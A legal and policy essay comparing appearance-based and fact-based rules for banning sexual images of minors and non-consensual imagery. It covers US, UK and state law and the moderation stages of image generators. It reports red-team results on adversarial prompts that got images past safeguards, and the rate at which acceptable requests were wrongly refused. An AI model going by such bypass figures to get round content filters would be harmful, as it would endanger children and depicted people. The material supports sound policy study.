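# Appearance-based and fact-based prohibitions in generative AI content policy

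## What an appearance rule and a fact rule each test

Legislatures ban some images, and the companies that run image generators ban many more. The law is most developed for sexual images of children and for sexual images of real people who did not consent to them. Lawmakers and companies use two kinds of rule to decide whether a picture is prohibited. An appearance rule depends on how the picture looks, while a fact rule depends on facts about a real person, such as their date of birth, their name, or whether they consented. With a photograph of a person, an investigator can at least try to check a viewer's impression against the facts, because someone was in front of the camera. A generated picture can look just as much like a photograph without showing a real person, and then there are no such facts to check.

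One sexual image might show an adult performer who looks 16, and another might show an AI-generated figure who also looks 16, captioned "aged 25". Most viewers would guess the same age for both, but only the performer has an actual age, which a birth certificate can confirm.

An image much like the performer's came before a federal jury in Puerto Rico. Héctor Ramos-Vega, one of the public defenders, described the case in The Federal Lawyer (2010). A customs officer, two immigration agents and two paediatricians all judged an actress on his client's DVD to be a minor, and one paediatrician told the jury that she was 100 percent sure. The client faced between five and 20 years in prison. The defence team found the actress through an internet search and a MySpace message, and she came to court with documents showing that she had been 19 at the time of filming. The government asked for a recess,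 then moved to dismiss the charges.

A defence lawyer could not find the actress behind a generated figure, because there is none, and the caption is only as reliable as the person who typed it.

An appearance rule prohibits output that looks a certain way to a viewer, whatever the facts behind it. Both images break an appearance rule against sexual pictures of people who seem under 18. A fact rule applies only if something is true of a real person, such as their age, identity or lack of consent. Neither image breaks a fact rule about age, because the performer is over 18 and the generated figure is not a real person. A combined rule uses both tests, for example an appearance test with a defence based on facts. Apparent age is the age a viewer or classifier would assign to the person shown. Stated age is the age given in a prompt, caption or story, and it may match neither the appearance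 nor the facts.

US federal law contains all three kinds of rule in two nearby sections. (The statute uses the term "child pornography"; most writers now say child sexual abuse material, or CSAM.) In the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2256*, Congress wrote a fact rule for images whose production involved a real minor and an appearance rule for computer images "indistinguishable" from one of a minor, meaning that an ordinary viewer would conclude that the minor was real. Congress adopted that definition of "indistinguishable", which excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, after the Supreme Court struck down a looser rule in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2252A* turns the appearance rule into a combined rule, because a defendant can avoid conviction by proving that everyone shown was a real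 adult at the time, or that nobody used an actual minor to make the image. The film from San Juan fits the first defence and the generated figure fits the second, though obscenity law might still apply to the figure.

### Who is in the picture

Whether there is any fact to find depends on the kind of subject. The subject may be a real person recorded by a camera, a real person in an altered image (which US courts call a morphed image), or an invented person generated by a model.

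| Subject | Age | Identity | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person, photographed | A date of birth, to set against the date of the picture | A real name, whether or not anyone knows it | Given or withheld, separately for the act, the recording and the sharing |
| Real person, altered image | The person's real age, though the body shown may suggest another | The person whose face or other features survive the change | Given or withheld for the alteration; agreeing to the original photograph does not settle it |
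| Invented person | None; only apparent age and perhaps stated age | None, unless the figure resembles somebody | None; nobody exists to give or withhold it |

When real people are photographed, the law can require someone to record the facts. Under section 2257 of the same title, producers of sexually explicit films and pictures must examine each performer's identity document, record the name and date of birth, and label every copy with the location of those records. A fact rule works fairly well in an industry that keeps such records, but the maker of an invented figure has no performer whose identity document could be checked.

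A rule for altered images can also depend on facts, but a legislature has to choose which facts count. Congress defined "identifiable minor" broadly, as a person who was under 18 when the image was made or whose picture as a minor was used to make it. An image made today from a 30-year-old's childhood photograph can therefore qualify. The person must be recognisable by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, but prosecutors need not prove who the person is. For these images, Congress also ruled out the defence that nobody used an actual minor.

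A pure fact rule about age does not cover the invented people in the bottom row of the table. A legislature can accept that gap, as Colorado roughly has, according to Vivek (2026) in *Deepfakes and AI-Generated Intimate Images Involving Minors*, a memorandum for the state's legislature. Colorado criminalises AI-generated abuse material only if it depicts an identifiable child, which excludes wholly synthetic children. Nebraska has an appearance rule, under which it is enough that a reasonable person would take the figure for an actual child. The remaining option is to rely on stated age, but then anyone can turn a prohibited image into a permitted one by changing the number in the caption. Stated age may still be useful as evidence alongside other things, but it cannot be the only test.

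Some pictures are hard to assign to a row. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) imagine investigators who find an AI-generated intimate image in a place where possessing one is a crime only if the subject is real. The investigators cannot tell whether she is. A face swap may carry a real person's likeness because of how it is made. A fully generated face is harder to classify, because a model can reproduce all or part of a face from its training data, and Mai and colleagues found no guidance on how close a resemblance has to be before a person counts as identifiable.

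Consent is harder still to judge, because it usually isn't visible in the picture. A couple's private video looks the same whether both of them agreed to post it or only one did. In the case behind *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation, an Instagram user complained that a clip was an AI impersonation of a friend. Meta left it up. The company told the Board that it had no indication that the woman was a real person, and that the same clip would have broken its rules if she had reported it herself. Meta infers lack of consent from evidence outside the image: a report from the person shown, a vengeful caption, police records, press coverage. Private individuals can rarely rely on the police or press, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* pointed out, so they have to find and report the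 image themselves. The Board overturned Meta's decision and recommended that the company treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation of real people as non-consensual by default. In practice that replaces a question about consent with one about identity, which is easier to answer but still a matter of fact.

### What the prohibition is for

The right test depends on the harm a rule is meant to prevent, and defenders of these prohibitions have at least four in mind.

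The oldest concern is abuse during production. Photographing the abuse of a child requires a real child, so this harm supports a fact rule, which would cover neither the adult performer nor the invented figure. Generative models complicate this a little, because real abuse can be part of the training data behind an output that depicts no real person. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, cite LAION-5B, a widely used training set of five billion captioned images that contained links to CSAM. Vivek puts the number of suspect entries at 3,226 or more. Early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion were trained on that data. But this is equally true of every landscape the same model produces, so it is a good reason to regulate training data but a poor basis for deciding which outputs to prohibit.

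Injury to the person shown is a reason for a fact rule about identity and consent. The evidence for this harm is fairly direct. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes harm the people in them, and report that victims describe humiliation, anxiety and loss of control even when the material is entirely synthetic. Extortion and bullying among classmates also injure the person shown. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* treats any use of a likeness without consent as a separate wrong, and on that view the injury need not depend on sexual content. Appearance still matters, since other people have to recognise the victim, but the relevant test is resemblance to a particular person rather than apparent age.

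Concern about effects on viewers supports an appearance rule instead. If the worry is that these images make abuse seem normal or lead some viewers to commit worse offences, what the viewer sees matters more than the actual age of anyone depicted. The evidence for such effects is much thinner. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a study of CSAM users in which those who viewed more often, and viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. They also mention population studies that linked easier access to pornography, including CSAM, with lower rates of sexual offending. None of these were controlled experiments, so they can't establish how generated images affect viewers. The philosophers Moen and Sterri have argued that material made without a real child may harm nobody and might even prevent some offences. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject this argument for AI material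 as it now circulates, partly because so much of it depicts real children, but they leave room for research on some carefully controlled form.

The argument from viewers also supports a broader ban than most of its supporters want. It applies to an adult performer who looks like a minor as much as to a generated figure, since viewers see the same thing in both cases. Congress did not go that far, and allowed a defense where every performer was an adult.

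Obstruction of police work is also a reason to prohibit images based on appearance, but only realistic ones. Investigators who cannot tell whether the child in a picture is real have to spend time finding out, which Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue delays help for real children. Police often establish a person's age by first identifying them, as Vivek notes, but they cannot identify an invented person. Cartoons do not cause these problems, which is consistent with the exception for drawings in the federal definition. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2003) said the bill behind that definition was meant to restore the government's ability to prosecute these offences successfully.

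### Where a service can apply a rule

A company that hosts an image generator can intervene at the prompt, at the uploaded picture, at the output, and after a complaint. It has different evidence at each stage.

When a user submits a prompt, the company has only text to check. The text may include a name or an age, but the company cannot verify either. It also cannot assess apparent age, because no image exists yet.

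OpenAI compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reports CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. A match is about as close to establishing a fact as an automated check can get, because someone has already identified that image. When an image matches nothing, the company must judge it by appearance. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts each upload into no photorealistic person, adult or child, and counts borderline cases as children. It acknowledges that the classifier may flag younger-looking adults. At launch, users could generate a photorealistic child from text, within the other safety rules, but could not edit an uploaded photograph of one. That restriction has a factual purpose, protecting real children, but OpenAI applies it based only on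 how the person in the image looks.

A harmless photograph and a harmless instruction can together produce a prohibited edit, so the safeguards described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* include a check on the uploaded image and the prompt together.

At the output stage, the company can see everything it needs to apply an appearance rule but almost nothing it needs to apply a fact rule. It does know what the user typed and uploaded, which helps with altered images. Checking both the prompt and the image also catches more violations than either check alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test using prompts designed to produce violations of all kinds, including sexual ones, which yielded 685 violating images in standard mode. The prompt check caught 77.2% of them, the image check caught 87.3%, and at least one of the two caught 96.1%.

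The person shown in an image can often first say who she is, how old she was and that she did not consent only when she files a complaint, after the image has been shared. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid removal request. Complaints can also be false, and Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not generally rely on reports from unverified third parties because some would target images that consenting adults had chosen to share.

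Consent is one fact that a service can collect in advance. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) said that the company's video generator would block depictions of real people except users who had opted in to the use of their likeness, which gave OpenAI a record to check before generating anything. The app closed in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

All of this assumes that someone hosts the model and can see its prompts and outputs. Mai and colleagues point out that once people have downloaded an open-weight model, whose files anybody can run at home, its developer sees neither. The rules then depend on whatever safeguards the developer built into the model, and on enforcement after the image has turned up somewhere.

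Verifying a user's age does not establish the age of the person shown, unless the user has uploaded a picture of themselves. A 40-year-old, for example, can upload a photograph of a child. OpenAI handled the two ages separately in Sora 2. It applied stricter moderation to users it believed to be under 18, and it set tighter limits on any video based on an upload that seemed to show a minor, whatever the user's age.

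### Two kinds of mistake

A prohibited output that the system lets through is wrongly allowed. A permitted output that the system refuses is wrongly blocked. (NIST, the US standards institute, calls the matching errors in its age tests false positives and false negatives, in that order, because a "positive" there means that the software has put somebody above the age limit.)

Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the rule. Under a fact rule, a service that refuses the picture of the adult who looks 16 has wrongly blocked her. Under an appearance rule, the refusal is correct and will not show up in any error rate, although she loses just as much. The generated figure has no true age, so the only way to check a classifier's judgment of it is to ask what ordinary viewers would conclude, and viewers can disagree.

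Blocking more violating images tends to mean refusing more acceptable requests. OpenAI tested its 4o image generator on prompts from people trying to defeat the safeguards. With the chat model's refusals switched off, the system produced violating output 4.5% of the time and refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. With them switched on, violations fell to 2.9% and refusals of acceptable requests rose to 14.4%. These figures cover every policy area. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary use, the system refused under 1% of acceptable requests in both set-ups. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported that 1.09% of adversarial prompts to one of its two models, and 1.41% to the other, led to an unsafe image reaching the user. It didn't report how often the system refused permitted requests.

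## Apparent age in United States law

Lawmakers in the United States have wide power to punish sexual images of real children but much less power to punish images that only appear to show real children. The Supreme Court settled this in a line of cases that ended in 2002, when convincing computer-generated people still came from film studios. In August 2026 a federal appeals court applied those cases, with misgivings the judges stated in writing, to a man accused of using an image generator on his laptop to make obscene images of children.

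### Harm to real children

Sexual material loses First Amendment protection if it is obscene under the three-part test from *Miller v. California* (1973), as set out by the Congressional Research Service (2008). The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex; the work must show, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines; and the work as a whole must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A jury can apply this test by looking at the work, without knowing whether anyone posed for it, who they were, or how old they were.

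*New York v. Ferber* (1982) created a separate category that depends on those facts. New York had made it a crime to promote a sexual performance by a child under 16, whether or not the result was obscene. A man sold two such films to an undercover officer. The state's highest court threw out his conviction because the statute could also cover medical and educational works, but the Supreme Court reversed. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the text of the appeals ruling, gives the Court's reasons. The images are a permanent record of a child's abuse, and circulating them makes the harm worse. Selling them gives people a financial motive to produce more. The images have negligible value, and the state has an extremely strong interest in protecting children from exploitation.

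Most of this reasoning does not apply when no real child is involved. The *Ferber* Court even suggested that a director with an artistic need could cast an adult who looked younger.

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish the mere possession of obscenity in the home. Georgia had argued that it was protecting people's minds from the effects of obscene films, but the Court did not consider that a legitimate reason for the ban. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), a man convicted of possessing four sexual photographs of adolescents relied on *Stanley*, and the Court rejected this defense. It reasoned that Ohio was trying to destroy a market that exploited children and could punish possession to do so. The Court added that offenders use such pictures to seduce other children. That concern applies whether or not the child in the picture is real, and the government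 later raised it repeatedly.

By 1990, it was illegal to possess sexual pictures of real children, even at home, where adults could legally keep obscene films of other adults. The Supreme Court had not yet considered pictures for which no child had posed.

### The 1996 Act and *Free Speech Coalition*

Until 1996, the federal definition of child pornography covered only images made with actual minors. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended it to any visual depiction that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, and to material promoted in a way that conveyed the same impression. A first offence of possession carried up to five years in prison, and producing or distributing the material carried up to 15.

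This was close to a pure appearance rule. Someone who made or distributed a film could avoid conviction by showing that every performer was an adult and that nobody had marketed them as minors. Someone who only owned the film could not use that defence, and it did not cover images made entirely on a computer.

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, challenged the Act together with a painter of nudes, a photographer and the publisher of a book on nudism. They won in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), arguing that the statute itself, rather than its use against a particular person, was overbroad. Courts strike down a law as overbroad when it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech.

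The Act did not fit either category the Court already recognised. It was not an obscenity law, because it did not require the material to meet the *Miller* test. A single scene could make a film illegal however serious the rest of it was, and the Court named *Traffic*, *American Beauty* and versions of *Romeo and Juliet* as films at risk. *Ferber* did not cover the Act either, because no child had been involved in making the images. One appeals judge had proposed adding computer-made child pornography to the list of unprotected speech, but the majority in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) kept to the existing list, which includes "pornography produced with real children".

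The government therefore had to justify the ban by the harm such images might do once they existed, and it offered four arguments.

Offenders could show the images to children to persuade them to take part in sexual activity. The Court replied that cartoons and video games can be used the same way, and that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because a child might see it.

The government also argued that the images whet paedophiles' appetites and encourage them to commit abuse. The majority found only a remote connection between the images and any later crime, and held that a mere tendency to encourage unlawful acts is not enough to justify a ban. It left open the possibility that a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" could justify one.

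The government also argued that if real and computer-made images circulate in the same market, it has to suppress both to eliminate the real ones. The Court found this implausible. If the two were interchangeable, it reasoned, computer-made images would replace real ones, because few producers would risk prison for abusing a child when they could make the images with a computer. This may be true of people who produce images for money, but it is less convincing for someone who abuses a child for other reasons and records it.

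The last argument was that if experts cannot tell a fake from a photograph, prosecutors may struggle to convict people who own photographs. The Court rejected this argument, holding that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech, and that "protected speech does not become unprotected merely because it resembles the latter."

The majority also rejected the government's argument that the Act's defence for adult performers was a safeguard. Making defendants prove that their speech was lawful raised serious constitutional difficulties, and someone who had only bought or downloaded a film might have no way to find out who the actors were or whether they existed.

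### O'Connor's partial dissent

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2002) distinguished pornography with adults who look young from pornography generated wholly by computer, and thought the majority had treated the two as one. She agreed that Congress could not ban films with youthful-looking adults, and pointed out that a person who owned just three of them would have no defence. She would have upheld the ban on the computer-made images, and Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Scalia joined that part of her opinion.

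O'Connor treated computer-made images as having some First Amendment protection because no child is harmed in making them. The ban therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law. To show a compelling interest, she relied on the government's arguments that such images whet child molesters' appetites and can be used to seduce children, and even more on the prospect of defendants claiming that real photographs were fake. The challengers said no defendant had yet succeeded with that claim. She allowed that they might be right, but thought Congress did not have to wait until one did. Her evidence that the technology was advancing quickly included *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, a computer-animated film from the previous year.

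In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), Justice O'Connor read "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from", which would make the law narrow enough by excluding cartoons and statues. She also said the challengers had to show that the ban would catch a substantial amount of valuable or harmless speech. In her view they had not, because they gave no example of a wholly computer-generated work that had serious value and fell under the ban.

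Under her approach, material showing an adult performer who looks 16 is legal, but material showing a generated figure who looks 16 is not. She treated the performer's real age as decisive and counted the absence of a real person against the generated figure. This combined rule makes sense if the main danger is confusion at trial, since a defendant can trace a performer but not a generated figure. Her point about missing examples is weaker now. In 2002 a director who wanted a young-looking Juliet had to hire an actor, but a director can now generate one, so a challenger could much more easily find a serious film that the ban would cover.

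### Congress's reply in 2003

Congress passed the PROTECT Act in April 2003, a year after the ruling. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* shows how the act changed section 2256. It replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from", narrowed the rule from all visual depictions to digital and computer images, and shortened the list of sexual conduct covered. The act also defined "indistinguishable" by what an ordinary viewer would conclude. This is a reasonable-viewer test, nearly the same as O'Connor's.

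The new defence was much closer to what the majority wanted. The earlier version, which the U.S. Code preserves in its amendment notes, required the defendant to show both that every performer was an adult and that he had not promoted the material as showing minors. Congress dropped the condition about promotion and extended the defence to possession. It also let the defendant show instead that nobody used an actual minor to produce the material (quoted in OpenJurist's *18 USC 2252A*). O'Connor would have let Congress ban the generated figure outright, but under the 2003 Act its maker can still avoid conviction if he can prove that he made it without using an actual minor.

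That proviso brings back the burden-of-proof problem the majority had raised. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the 2003 version avoids it.

Congress also created a new obscenity offence. Section 1466A of the U.S. Code, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, and does not require that the minor depicted actually exist.

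| Federal provision | What the image must show | Does it matter whether a minor was real? | Must it be obscene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2256(8)(A) | Sexually explicit conduct, with a minor used in production | Yes, and prosecutors must prove it | No |
| 2256(8)(B), with the defence in 2252A(c) | A computer image that is of a minor, or that an ordinary viewer would take for an actual one | Yes, but the defendant must prove that nobody used one | No |
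| 1466A(a)(1) and (b)(1) | A minor in sexually explicit conduct, in any medium | No | Yes |
| 1466A(a)(2) and (b)(2) | What "appears to be" a minor, in a shorter list of acts | No | Not fully; it must lack serious value |

The provision in the bottom row reuses the phrase that the Court had just struck down. It uses only the last of the *Miller* test's three parts, so it can apply to material that no jury has found obscene. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* noted that the 2003 Act would again ban some non-obscene material. Of the four provisions, this one is the hardest to reconcile with *Free Speech Coalition*.

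Section 1466A's obscenity provision is on firmer constitutional ground because the First Amendment already did not protect obscenity. It can apply to images that are far from photorealistic. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review Eddie Seaton's conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer that, they wrote, involved no real or real-looking person. The jury in such a case can judge age only by the character's apparent age and any age stated in the caption or story, and the section does not specify how to weigh them.

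One part of the 2003 Act punishes anyone who offers or requests material in a way that reflects the belief, or is meant to make someone else believe, that it shows a real minor in sexually explicit conduct or is an obscene depiction of a minor. The Supreme Court upheld this offence in *United States v. Williams* (2008), reasoning that offers to engage in illegal transactions have no First Amendment protection. A seller who passes off a generated image as a photograph of a real child therefore commits a crime even though the child does not exist, and the defence that nobody used an actual minor does not apply. Accurately describing the same image as computer-made is not an offence under this provision unless the image is obscene. The Court also repeated its 2002 position that the child-protection rationale does not extend to material produced without children.

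### *United States v. Anderegg*

For more than 20 years, nobody could easily make the kind of image that O'Connor worried about. Then, in October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what appeared to be AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account. Investigators traced the messages to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and allege that he made hundreds of photorealistic images with Stable Diffusion on his laptop. Prosecutors charged him with producing obscene images, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16, and possessing them.

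The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and let the other charges stand. The government appealed, and the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, affirmed the dismissal on 25 August 2026. Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel that *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* controlled the case and that only the Supreme Court could change the limits they set.

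Two concessions by the government strongly influenced the outcome. It accepted that the images did not depict an actual child and could not be linked to one, so *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not apply. It also accepted that the possession charge would rely solely on Anderegg having the images at home, which clearly brought the case under *Stanley*.

The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg had gone beyond possession and used interstate commerce, since the laptop had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The panel answered that the interstate commerce element of the offence only gives Congress the authority to legislate, and that the reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued, citing a sentence in *Williams*, that *Stanley* protects only obscenity involving adults. The panel read that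 sentence as a description of earlier cases and held that *Stanley* had depended on where the man kept his films, not on what they showed.

*Stanley* had left room for a state to override the right for compelling reasons, and here the government repeated its 2002 arguments about grooming, encouragement, the market and the difficulty of proof. The judges compared its brief with the one filed in *Free Speech Coalition* and concluded that it was largely restating its case. According to the text on Law.co, they also looked for the stronger link to abuse that the Supreme Court had said might change its mind, and found the research inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9% of possession offenders had also engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside the offence. But that figure covers only people already convicted under the child pornography laws, so it cannot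 show whether the images led to the conduct. The Commission had reported in 2012 that most research at the time suggested that viewing such material does not cause people to commit sex offences in the absence of other risk factors.

The court held section 1466A(b)(1) unconstitutional only as applied to Anderegg's possession at home, and left the statute in place for other cases. *Stanley* does not protect selling, sending or importing obscenity, so the distribution and transfer charges remain. The production charge also remains, because the trial judge had declined to extend *Stanley* to making images and the appeal did not concern that question.

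The government can currently prosecute Anderegg for generating an image on his laptop but not for keeping it there. This limit matters little to prosecutors when the defendant made the images himself. It matters more when he got them from someone else, but they can still charge him under section 1466A with receiving them. In 2008 the Fourth Circuit held in *United States v. Whorley* that *Stanley* does not stop the government from regulating the channels of commerce, and a download normally travels through one. A right to keep obscene images at home may not mean much if the government can punish every way of obtaining them, but *Stanley* has had that weakness since the 1970s.

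The protection also applies only inside the home. An August 2026 survey of the law by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, describes *United States v. Yener*, in which a federal court in Florida followed the trial judge's reasoning in *Anderegg* but refused to dismiss the charge, because investigators had found the AI-generated images on a phone at a diner and in a storage unit. The court declined to treat a phone outside the home as equivalent to a house.

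Judge Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined but Judge Pryor did not. In it, he asked the Supreme Court for further guidance on computer-made images "if an appropriate case should arise." He recalled that O'Connor had foreseen the problem, and that Justice Thomas had written in 2002 that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images if technology made it impossible to enforce the laws against real abuse images. Lee also raised an argument that the government had not made, which was that if developers train models on real abuse material, demand for generated images might create demand for real ones, and the concerns in *Osborne* would apply again. He wrote that the record in Anderegg's case was too thin to evaluate this.

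Lee's argument about training depends on facts about the model that a viewer cannot see in the image. It would be strongest against someone who collects abuse images to train a model, and weaker against a user who does not know what images the developer trained it on.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a rehearing order or a Supreme Court petition. The government normally has 90 days to file a petition, and that period would have ended on 23 November unless it had asked for rehearing or more time. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) called Supreme Court review likely. Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) argued in November that the justices need to clarify the law.

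### State laws with and without a real child

Without waiting for the Supreme Court, at least 30 states had amended their laws by July 2026 to cover AI-generated material, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Most of these laws combine a test of appearance with a description of how the image was made, but they differ on whether it must involve a real child.

Colorado's law is fairly secure against constitutional challenge because it requires an identifiable child. The *Free Speech Coalition* majority noted that altered pictures of real children affect those children's interests and are closer to the images in *Ferber*, although it did not rule on them.

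By contrast, the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2678*, which the governor has signed, defines "minor" to include a visual depiction that is indistinguishable from an actual minor, meaning that a viewer would reasonably conclude that it shows one. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* lists the Arizona law among those that require an actual minor, but the legislature's summary contradicts this. The new definition would add nothing if the child had to be real.

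Arizona's wording resembles the federal definition of 2003, but the official summary mentions neither an obscenity requirement nor a defence for people who can show that no child was involved. Without these, the law is hard to reconcile with the 2002 ruling. The state could argue that the Supreme Court struck down "appears to be" and has never ruled on "indistinguishable", but the majority struck down the provision even though O'Connor had proposed reading it that way. The majority's reasons apply at least as well to a photorealistic image as to a crude one, since neither involves a child. The Arizona definition might also cover images of an adult performer who looks 16, which even O'Connor thought the First Amendment protected. Arizona prosecutors can probably use the law safely where a real child appears or the image is obscene, but a non-obscene image of an invented figure would be a poor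 test case for them.

The Alabama, Arkansas and California laws raise similar doubts to the extent that they reach material that is neither obscene nor made with a real child. Alabama and Arkansas require an image "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual minor. The doubts are stronger for California, whose statute NAAG quotes as covering AI-generated data "depicting what appears to be a person under 18 years of age," wording very close to that of the 1996 Act.

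Texas's SB 20, in force since September 2025, applies whether or not the image shows an actual child. WashU Law suggests that such broad prohibitions may conflict with *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. But SB 20 covers only obscene material, and the Supreme Court struck down the 1996 Act in *Ashcroft* partly because the Act had no such limit. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Court confirmed that a law restricting only unprotected speech, such as obscenity, needs no more than a rational basis. The Texas ban on promoting these images should therefore survive a constitutional challenge.

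Texas's ban on possessing obscene generated images is more vulnerable. *Stanley* concerned a state law, and a Texan who kept such images at home could make the same argument as Anderegg. WBAP's *First Amendment Protects At-Home Possession Of AI Child Sex Abuse Images* (2026) called the ruling in Anderegg's case a potential test for Texas law. However, Texas is in a different federal circuit, and its courts do not have to follow the Seventh Circuit.

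### Whether realistic fakes defeat prosecution

Better technology has strengthened the government's argument about proof more than its other three arguments. That argument was a forecast in 2002, but in *Anderegg* the government said that generated images were making it increasingly hard to prove that a picture shows a real child, and that investigators would waste time searching for children who do not exist. Lee added in a concurrence that offenders may disguise photographs of real abuse to look computer-made. Lyons (2026) argued in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the scale of AI-generated material is reason enough to reconsider the Court's rationales.

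According to NAAG, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025, of which it considered more than 182,000 actionable. These figures are good evidence of a heavier workload but much weaker evidence of failed trials, because the reports include text prompts and uploads of already known images as well as new realistic fakes. To meet Thomas's condition, the government would need cases in which it had a photograph of a real child and lost, or dropped the charge, because it could not rule out that AI had generated the image. It did not present such cases in *Anderegg*, where the difficulty did not arise because it had conceded that Anderegg's own images were not of real children.

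Under section 2252A, federal prosecutors can already charge the owner of an image without knowing whether it is real, and the owner must then prove that nobody used an actual minor to make it. This may be unfair to people who don't know where an image came from, and it may be unconstitutional, but while the rule stands, a convincing fake does not automatically lead to an acquittal. The rule also weakens the case for punishing possession of images that everyone agrees are synthetic.

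The argument about wasted investigations is harder to reject, because a realistic fake can take up police time even if nobody goes on trial. The Court's 2002 reply concerned lawful speech that resembles unlawful speech and did not really address this problem. But the wasted time comes mostly from images in circulation. A file that stays on someone's laptop cannot prompt a search for a missing child until police find it, and distributing it is still a crime if it is obscene. The argument therefore supports the charges Anderegg still faces better than the one the court dismissed.

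Congress may bring the question back to the Court more directly. The Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, which was still in a House committee in July 2026, would abolish the defence that no actual minor was used. Owning a non-obscene image of an invented person could then lead to prison because of how the image looks, much as it could under the 1996 Act. Unlike under that Act, the image would have to be indistinguishable from a real one. The ENFORCE Act, which the Senate passed in December 2025, is less likely to provoke that challenge because it would attach sex-offender registration and other consequences of the child pornography laws to convictions under section 1466A, which generally requires the material to be obscene.

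## Apparent age in UK, Canadian and European law

Since the 1990s, English law has made it a crime to make or possess a computer-made picture that looks like an indecent photograph of a child. Prosecutors do not have to show that the picture is obscene or that the child exists. The law also covers pictures kept at home, so the argument that removed one of the charges against Steven Anderegg in Wisconsin would not have helped him in England. Canada and most of the European Union also prohibit realistic images of invented children.

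Governments in these countries must also justify limits on expression and private life, but under a different test from the American one. The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, including protecting morals and preventing crime. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows reasonable limits that the government can justify. Judges in both systems weigh the restriction against its purpose. Canadian courts can strike down a law or repair it by reading exceptions into it, but British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

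### Photographs and pseudo-photographs in English law

The Protection of Children Act 1978 prohibits taking, making and distributing indecent photographs of anyone under 18, and a 1988 Act covers simple possession. For a real photograph this is a fact rule, because the person must actually have been under 18. Prosecutors do not need a name or birth certificate, because the 1978 Act lets a jury infer age from "the evidence as a whole". In the late 1990s, the Court of Appeal held in *R v Land* that jurors could judge a young person's age by looking at the picture, and that a paediatrician's opinion was inadmissible because an expert was no better placed to judge than they were. An English jury would therefore not have heard from the paediatrician in Puerto Rico who was 100 percent sure about the actress's age, though the actress's documents would have settled the case in England too.

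Parliament added a different test in 1994 for "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it conveys the impression that the person shown is a child, or if the "predominant impression" is of a child even though some of the physical characteristics are those of an adult. The second condition was useful against composites that combined a child's face with an adult's body. It also stops users of image generators from escaping the law by giving a childlike figure one or two adult features.

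This rule depends on appearance, and evidence of age cannot rebut it. An indecent generated image of a figure who looks 16 is illegal even if the caption says "aged 25". A photograph of an adult performer who looks 16 is legal, because the law goes by her real age. Justice O'Connor would have drawn roughly the same line in American law. An adult who generated an indecent image of herself looking 16 would break the English law, because her real age is irrelevant to a pseudo-photograph.

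The image must look like a photograph. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the High Court held that pieces of two different photographs visibly taped together did not qualify, although it thought a photocopy of them might. The test did not cover drawings or cartoons.

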